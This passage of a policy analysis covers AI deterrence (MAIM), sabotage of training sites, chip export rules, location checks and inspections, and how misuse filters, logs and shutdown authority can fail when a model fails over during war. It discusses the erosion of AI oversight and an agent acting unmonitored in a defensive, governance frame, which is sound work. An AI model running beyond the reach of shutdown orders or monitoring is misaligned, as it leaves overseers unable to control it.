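An attacker can't realistically destroy a finished model that has copies in several places, so the threat of sabotage is strongest before training ends.

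Spreading a training run over several sites would weaken that threat too. Suppose a project has a year of work left, divided equally among eight sites, and can continue when some fail. Destroying one site would extend the remaining work to about 14 months, and destroying four would extend it to two years. No leading developer has yet shown that it could continue a training run after losing sites this way, so a big campus remains a good target for anyone trying to cause delay.

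Cheaper training could eventually matter more. A reader commenting on Delaney's review assumes that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years, and a government could hide it in an ordinary building. But the hidden project would only match today's best model, and its rivals would have better ones by then. Cheaper training therefore weakens a threat meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability more than it weakens a threat meant to stop one country from pulling far ahead.

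Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that falls behind can catch up by stealing weights, without an attack. Better security would make a lead last longer, which could give a rival more reason to use force. A country with few accelerators would gain less from theft.

### Limiting escalation

The RAND researchers worry most that two governments would watch each other in near-paranoia, each ready to start a war on ambiguous evidence, a situation they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the AI race, and that a known sequence of steps, starting with minor sabotage, gives both sides chances to stop and negotiate.

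The lower steps are fairly believable, since states already hack each other. A Chinese missile strike on the United States is much harder to believe. Delaney notes that China seems to have no long-range missile that American commanders could be sure was not nuclear-armed, so a strike on a data centre could look like the start of a nuclear war.

Secret sabotage carries less risk of war but sends a weaker message. A developer that blames a ruined training run on faulty chips learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja say the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who is responsible. That may be true of sabotage in general, but a government won't learn from it which activity to give up. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country could also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems, and so overestimate its chance of winning.

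### What the 2026 strikes show

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) cites Iran's drone attacks on data centres as an example of how a state can degrade an enemy's AI capacity. The attacks did this on a small scale, but Iran gave no sign of trying to stop a frontier AI project. Ukrainian strikes halted AI training at Yandex, but Ukraine called them retaliation, and Russia was already far behind the leaders in AI.

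The strikes weaken one objection to MAIM. Delaney wrote that physical attacks on an adversary's civilian AI projects were far outside accepted behaviour, but governments have now attacked commercial data centres in several countries. Ukraine did so inside a nuclear-armed state without provoking a nuclear response. However, the attackers were all already fighting. MAIM might require a state to start a war, possibly against a nuclear power, and no state has yet started one by attacking a data centre.

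The aftermath also supports MIRI's point about delay. Yandex said it had moved its supercomputers to new sites, and most of Amazon's Gulf customers moved to other regions. A superpower could strike much harder, but its target would also have far more spare computing capacity.

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to America's continuing efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Five months later the United States and Israel were in a much wider war with Iran, which retaliated against third countries and private companies. That war makes the comparison less reassuring, especially as Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But the war had several causes, so it doesn't prove that sabotage leads to war.

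### Retaliation, defence and mutual restraint

MAIM is meant to discourage states from building a dominant AI, while most other proposals are meant to discourage attacks on AI sites and treat hardening very differently.

| Approach | What it relies on | Effect of hardening AI sites |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Rivals can disrupt a dangerous project | Weakens the threat |
| Retaliation | An attacker would suffer in return | Helps if enough survives to respond |
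| Defence | An attack would achieve little | Strengthens it |
| Mutual restraint | Both sides promise not to attack | Makes breaking the promise less tempting |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for retaliation in a nuclear standoff. Let V be the gain from disarming an enemy, π the chance that a first strike succeeds, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of striking. The attacker breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so it should strike only if V is greater than:

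V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile if the gain exceeds about 12. If the chance is 10%, the gain must exceed 910. Nuclear powers therefore hide and protect some of their weapons to make a first strike unlikely to disarm them.

The paper argues that a race to human-level AI has no such safeguard, because the winner would dominate the loser completely. This argument assumes that AI could neutralise nuclear weapons. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could neutralise all of them. A country can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and dozens of warheads might survive an attempt to disable the rest. If nuclear deterrence survives, a country that falls behind in AI has less to fear and so less reason to attack.

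Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while each dispersed, concealed and hardened its own systems. Neither would then gain much by breaking the promise. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours making the AI industry more resilient over trying to win the race or slow it down.

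Mazarr's plan depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, without giving one country a sudden, overwhelming advantage. If he is wrong, a hardened and concealed project could give one country that advantage, and its rivals would have lost an easy way to stop it. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

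India and Pakistan set a precedent for such a promise in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, despite several armed clashes. A similar pledge for AI would be harder to write, because there are far more data centres than nuclear facilities and armies use some of them. It could start with the few largest training sites, whose locations are already public. Rendall and colleagues say that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking a race. If they are right about China, the United States would give up little by making the pledge now.

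Neither protecting the most advanced AI projects from attack nor leaving them exposed has been shown to be safer. Leaving them exposed makes sense only if rivals can recognise a bid for dominance and stop it without starting a war, and the evidence for both is weak. Even then, rivals only need to be able to stop a project from racing ahead, so it can still have fire protection, backups and defences against drones.

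### Using force to enforce an agreement

In a 2023 *Time* article, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. Its members would be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement broke the ban. They would agree on the limit beforehand and restrict their own development too, whereas under MAIM each state judges for itself when a rival has gone too far.

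MIRI's essay proposes deterrence based on earlier limits, such as restrictions on making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Violations of these limits would be much easier to observe than automated research and would leave more time to respond. The restrictions would also require the world to give up or postpone some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja don't propose such restrictions, but they support part of the reasoning. They think wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless someone can detect violations and stop them.

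Several of the RAND researchers' objections to MAIM also apply here. Any threat to bomb data centres in China or the United States would be hard to believe because both countries could respond with nuclear weapons. A clear limit would reduce the risk of attacking by mistake but not the damage from the war that might follow. A country that never joined the agreement would also not be legally bound by it, and the United Nations Security Council could not authorise force against one of its five permanent members without that member's consent.

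The threat would be more credible against a smaller country, but an attack could still backfire. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned the attack and Iraq expanded a secret nuclear weapons programme. A country whose AI data centre was bombed might likewise rebuild it underground. Members could first cut off the supply of chips and spare parts, which would be slower than an airstrike but much less likely to start a war.

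## Compute governance and oversight during war

A government can't enforce an AI agreement by cutting off chips unless it knows who has them. Compute governance is the regulation of AI through its hardware, using export licences, reporting, chip tracking and inspection. It works only if officials can visit buildings, machines can respond to signals and owners can count their chips, and none of this is certain in a war zone.

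War can also interrupt supervision of the models themselves. Operators who move a model to another country in an emergency may bring it back online without the software that checks how people use it.

### Licences in peacetime

Exporters often need a licence to ship advanced American accelerators abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, can refuse the licence or attach conditions on security, customers and reporting. It can also approve a foreign data centre in advance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes a programme, extended to data centres in 2024, that let operators meeting physical and cyber security standards receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

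A company that can't import accelerators may still rent them in another country, a gap that a rule in effect since 19 November 2026 is meant to close. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100s to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS adds together linked sites that share work and copy data to one another, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting up a campus. Data centres must also investigate who owns their customers, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

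### The Gulf approvals

In November 2025 the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies: G42 in the UAE and Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised continuous monitoring, but gave no details. In January the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publicising the requirements.

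One known condition required both companies to phase out equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026). The article calls this a loyalty test and notes that G42 was one of only two non-American companies on an Iranian target list. The condition may have made G42 look more like an American ally, but leading a huge project with OpenAI and Oracle would have done that anyway.

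The UAE's terms for receiving advanced AI chips became much looser in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who in the country can receive them without a licence. The table also covers Saudi Arabia, which has long been in a group of countries that need licences.

| Recipient | Licence needed? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
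| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it |
| Eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI | No | Restrictions on certain uses and users still apply |
| Other companies in the UAE | Yes, unless BIS approves them by name | BIS has 30 days to decide on a request |
| Humain and other Saudi buyers | Apparently yes | Humain's detailed conditions are unpublished |

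G42 and Core42 must become American companies by the April deadline or apply again. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and exporters still have to keep records.

*US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, stresses that companies still need approval by name. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, call the change a significant relaxation and say it is unclear what the United States got in return. Both are right, because BIS still chooses the companies but no longer reviews each sale to them.

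Outsiders know even less about Saudi Arabia. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an American customer that Humain didn't name.

### Checking where a chip is

An accelerator can help prove its location. A server sends it a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. In one millisecond, a signal in optical fibre can travel to a point at most about 100 km away and back. If a chip in Abu Dhabi answers a server in Qatar within 4 milliseconds over fibre, it must be within about 400 km of that server.

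Nvidia already offers customers optional location monitoring, according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. Congress has been considering whether to require some form of check. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to China, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports. In November lawmakers were still negotiating over whether to include it in the annual defence bill.

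Inspections or company attestations could satisfy the Chip Security Act without electronic tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee's text requires only "periodic" audits. A company that knew the date of an audit could move incriminating equipment out beforehand.

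The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do it.

Feasibility depends partly on who is trying to cheat. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider the basic function straightforward to build but hard to secure against a powerful state. They estimated that secure versions were at least two years away. Anyone who extracts a chip's key can make another device impersonate it, so a check that catches ordinary smugglers might fail against an army that has captured the chips.

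War also makes honest replies less useful. Suppose an enemy cuts the cable to Qatar and traffic takes a 6,000 km detour. A reply then takes at least 60 milliseconds, which is consistent with a chip anywhere within 6,000 km, including much of China, so the check can no longer show that the chip hasn't moved. A server inside the UAE would narrow down the chip's location if the domestic network still worked.

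Chips cannot report if all their connections fail. A government could require chips to switch themselves off after a period without contact, but an enemy could then disable a country's AI services just by cutting its cables. A long grace period would avoid this, but it would also give smugglers time to move chips, which can be flown from the Gulf to China in less than a day. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would allow a milder response, in which companies tell BIS when a mechanism fails to give the required confirmation. In a war, BIS might receive thousands of these reports at once, nearly all about chips that were still in place or had burned.

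### Destroyed or diverted?

After a fire, the owner could report that 10,000 accelerators burnt when some of them are on their way to a buyer who can't get a licence. No published account describes anyone diverting chips from a site damaged in 2026, but outsiders would have trouble noticing if it happened.

Inspectors normally don't need to check every chip. If 5% of a site's chips are missing, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). A fire makes the same sample much less informative. Suppose 10% of the burnt chips have no readable serial number. Inspectors would then expect to fail to identify 6 of the 60 if nobody had stolen any, and about 9 if someone had taken 5% of the chips before the fire. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of three.

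Checking all 10,000 chips would reduce the role of chance. The inspectors would expect 1,000 unidentified chips if none were stolen and 1,450 if 500 were. But they would have to know how many serial numbers the fire should have destroyed, which varies from fire to fire.

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, International Atomic Energy Agency staff left the country. Months later, the agency still couldn't verify what had happened to about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. Uranium can at least be detected by its radiation, but Scher and Thiergart point out that lost chips have no such distinctive trait and look much like other computers from a distance.

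Before an attack, an owner could store abroad a list of each chip's serial number and place in the building. Investigators could then compare the list with the pattern of the fire to estimate which chips had burnt and which might have been stolen. Officials could classify unidentified chips as missing until there was evidence that they had burnt. Manufacturers could refuse software updates and repairs for missing chips, and alert the authorities if one contacted their servers. A thief could avoid this detection by keeping the chips offline, but would have more trouble maintaining them.

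Salvage needs supervision too. A scorched server may contain several working accelerators, and a scrap dealer could sell them.

### Inspection, secrecy and military sites

Physical inspection needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which countries declare the data centres that hold AI chips, record who owns the chips, and let foreign inspectors count a random sample. If inspectors feared that someone might move chips between visits, they could add cameras and controls on what leaves the building.

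Inspectors can't safely stay under bombardment, and a government at war may expel them as possible spies. Sealed cameras with batteries and their own storage could keep recording after a power or network failure. If the cameras survived, inspectors could review the footage when they returned.

The declarations could help an enemy choose targets. The Straits Times reports that the location of Stargate UAE was not publicly known before Iran released its video threatening the site. A government whose site had just been exposed might be reluctant to give an international body the addresses of its replacement sites.

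The government could instead publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the full list of addresses. The code wouldn't reveal the addresses, but it would no longer match if the government later changed the list. After the war, inspectors could get the list and use the code to confirm that it was the original. A match would show that nobody had altered the list, but not that the list was complete when the government wrote it.

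Dispersing compute makes it harder to inspect. Inspectors can detect a 5% loss at one large campus by sampling 60 chips, but they need 480 checks and eight visits to reach the same confidence at each of eight sites. Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating compute in fewer places, which would simplify inspection but also make the compute easier to bomb. They also doubt that intelligence agencies could reliably find secret data centres, except perhaps those with more than 50,000 AI chips. Splitting a campus into smaller sites could put each one below that size.

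Burying a site hides its size and what is happening inside. Inspectors can still count the chips if the host lets them in, but if the host refuses, satellites can't provide an independent check. Cooling equipment on the surface gives only a rough idea of the site's scale.

Mixing military and civilian computing also makes inspection harder, because armed forces rarely let foreign inspectors into their facilities. If a commercial AI cluster shared one of the mountain sites that the UAE is considering for military data, the government could cite military secrecy to keep inspectors away from both. Using separate buildings would make inspection easier for governments to accept and reduce the danger to civilian computing in an attack. Separation is harder to maintain when a government has only a few bunkers and many users compete for space in them.

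### Export rules in an evacuation

American controls also cover chips that have already left the United States. G42's exemption applies to chips in the UAE, so moving them to a safer country could require a new approval. Most buyers now also need a licence for advanced chips in Malaysia, which looked like a sensible backup location for a Gulf company, and in Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption.

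Even within the UAE, transferring the chips to a local company that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hasn't approved requires a licence. BIS can take 30 days to decide, which could be too slow in a war, since Amazon's second UAE zone failed less than a day after the first.

Moving customers' work instead of chips can also trigger the new controls. If an operator with two independent sites loses one and moves its Chinese customers' work to the other, the surviving site might exceed the threshold for computing provided to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule can apply to a change of use after the chips have arrived. The operator might therefore have to choose between breaking the rule and cutting off customers.

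Model weights are legally easier to move abroad than accelerators. The November rule formally removed an export control on weights that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce, though other restrictions on particular users can still apply. A developer could therefore probably send a model abroad within hours but would have to wait for permission to export its accelerators.

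BIS could approve emergency destinations in advance, perhaps with a limit on the number of chips and a requirement to report each move within a few days. A company might use the emergency permission to send chips somewhere BIS would normally refuse, but naming the destination and its operator beforehand would reduce that risk.

### What has to move with the model

During an emergency failover, engineers' first concern is to get the model answering requests again. They can do that with the weights, the software that runs the model, and enough accelerators, but they need more than these to supervise the model.

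| Oversight function | What the backup site needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | The filter software and computers to run it | Engineers give all the spare accelerators to the main model |
| Logs | Storage and a connection to reviewers | Earlier records remain in the damaged building |
| Access controls | A current list of users and permissions | An old list readmits someone the company has banned |
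| Staff | People on duty whose accounts work at the new site | The only trained team is sheltering from the attack |
| Shutdown authority | A named decision-maker and a working command route | A copy at a cut-off site never receives the order |

Monitoring can fail while the service keeps running. In March, Amazon's customers in the UAE lost its general monitoring tool. A misuse filter that relied on the same region could have failed the same way.

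Engineers have to decide what the model does when its filter doesn't respond. A system that "fails open" answers the user anyway, while one that "fails closed" refuses until the filter works again. Failing closed is safer against misuse, but an attacker can then stop the whole service by disabling the filter.

A shutdown order is harder to carry out after a failover because two copies of the model may be running. The original site could come back online after headquarters has started the replacement, and an order sent to one might not reach the other. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving each site a time-limited permission to run the model, like the expiring decryption keys described earlier.

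### A hypothetical failover

Suppose a developer handles 10 million requests a day from one region, and an attack disables that region. The model is running on another continent within ten minutes, but the misuse filter there won't be ready for 12 hours.

Suppose 1% of requests are urgent ones from hospitals and emergency services, and one request in 100,000 is a serious attempt at misuse, such as planning a cyberattack. In 12 hours the developer would receive 5 million requests, including 50,000 urgent ones and 50 attempts at misuse. The model refuses 80% of those attempts, and the filter normally stops 90% of the rest.

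| Response | Urgent requests answered | Expected successes at misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Normal service with the filter | 50,000 | 1 |
| Stop for 12 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Run without the filter | 50,000 | 10 |
| Run without the filter, with ten times as many attempts | 50,000 | 100 |
| Serve only verified urgent users, without the filter | 50,000 | 0.1 |

The last row assumes that verified users make only 1% of the usual attempts at misuse.

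If we count only urgent requests, running without the filter is better than stopping unless one successful misuse does more than 5,000 times as much harm as one unanswered urgent request. If attackers learn that the filter is down and make ten times as many attempts, the threshold falls to 500. Running without the filter looks reasonable for a model that can do little more than summarise documents. Stopping is probably better for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because a single success might kill thousands of people.

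Restricting the service is better than either of the other two choices in this example because it answers all the urgent requests with very little misuse. It works only if the developer has verified the users with urgent needs before the attack and can copy the list of verified users to the backup site. The developer could also switch everyone to a less capable model.

The developer should be able to keep logs in any case. If a request and its answer together take up 10 kilobytes, 5 million pairs take up 50 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap drive. Reviewers could later use the logs to find misuse and ban the users responsible, though perhaps too late to prevent the harm.

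Losing the monitor is more serious for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human involvement. An agent could make many damaging changes before anyone read its logs. A developer could pause agents until monitoring returned but still let the model answer questions.

### What published rules require

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all link the release of dangerous models to safeguards against misuse. A developer could reasonably conclude that it shouldn't run such a model after losing those safeguards. But no version published up to early 2026 has a specific rule for an armed attack that disables monitoring. None sets a maximum time that a model can run without monitoring or names the person who decides whether to keep running it.

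The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and give the models and their physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. For AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including some used in critical infrastructure, the Act requires automatic logs and a way for people to stop the system. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make these systems more robust. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in 2025 to delay them.

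The Act's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines for first reports. A developer has two days to report involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights. Neither the Act nor the code has a specific rule for keeping safeguards running during an armed attack.

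Critical-infrastructure law deals with continuity more directly. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud and data-centre companies to plan for backups, disaster recovery and crisis management, and to warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours. Technical standards under the Digital Operational Resilience Act require financial companies to plan for more specific dangers, including physical attacks, the loss of a data centre, and political instability where a supplier keeps data. These standards come closest to requiring preparation for war, but they aim to keep the financial service working, which a bank could do by restoring an AI model without its misuse filter.

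Regulators could fix this by requiring developers to include oversight in their recovery tests. A test would pass only if the filter blocked a sample of forbidden requests at the backup site, the logs reached reviewers, and a shutdown order worked. Small companies might find this expensive, so it makes sense to start with the most capable models and those that essential services rely on.

### Orders from a state at war

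A government might order an operator to keep a model running, switch it off, or give the armed forces access. Governments' powers to do this vary between countries. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other work. It is unclear whether the government could use the act to make a developer remove a model's safeguards. An older communications law lets the president take over or close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one, but Congress wrote it before the internet existed, and lawyers disagree about how much it covers.

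China's national defence mobilisation law allows the state to requisition civilian property. Russia's takeover decree lets the government appoint a temporary manager, who might then control the people and systems used to shut down a model.

A developer can refuse new terms for military use of its model, but it may have little control once an army relies on it. A dispute in the United States illustrates this. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the government in court, and early rulings were split between the two sides. The military still reportedly used Claude in the war with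 Iran, which began the day after Trump's order.

Orders can also conflict across borders. Suppose the UAE told an American company to keep a model running for its emergency services, but the company's headquarters wanted to stop it because the filter had failed. The UAE could control the building and pressure local staff, while headquarters might still be able to block decryption keys, software updates and user accounts. The outcome could depend on whether the machines had to restart before the two sides agreed. A contract signed in peacetime could settle who decides and which services continue during a dispute, though a government in an emergency might ignore it.

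Military access also reduces outside scrutiny. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company also offers such a system to civilians, the Act still covers the civilian use. American exporters must keep records of chips they ship to the UAE's armed forces, but the July rule doesn't require those forces to publish how they use the chips.

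Courts, parliamentary committees and internal inspectors can still examine some government orders, often in secret and after the event, but they need evidence that survives the war. A government could put each order in writing with an expiry date, and require the operator to send a sealed copy of the order and the relevant logs to a court or another independent body. If the only copy stayed in the data centre, a missile could destroy the evidence of how the government used the model. An enemy could learn a lot from a leak of these records, so they would need the same protection as other military secrets.
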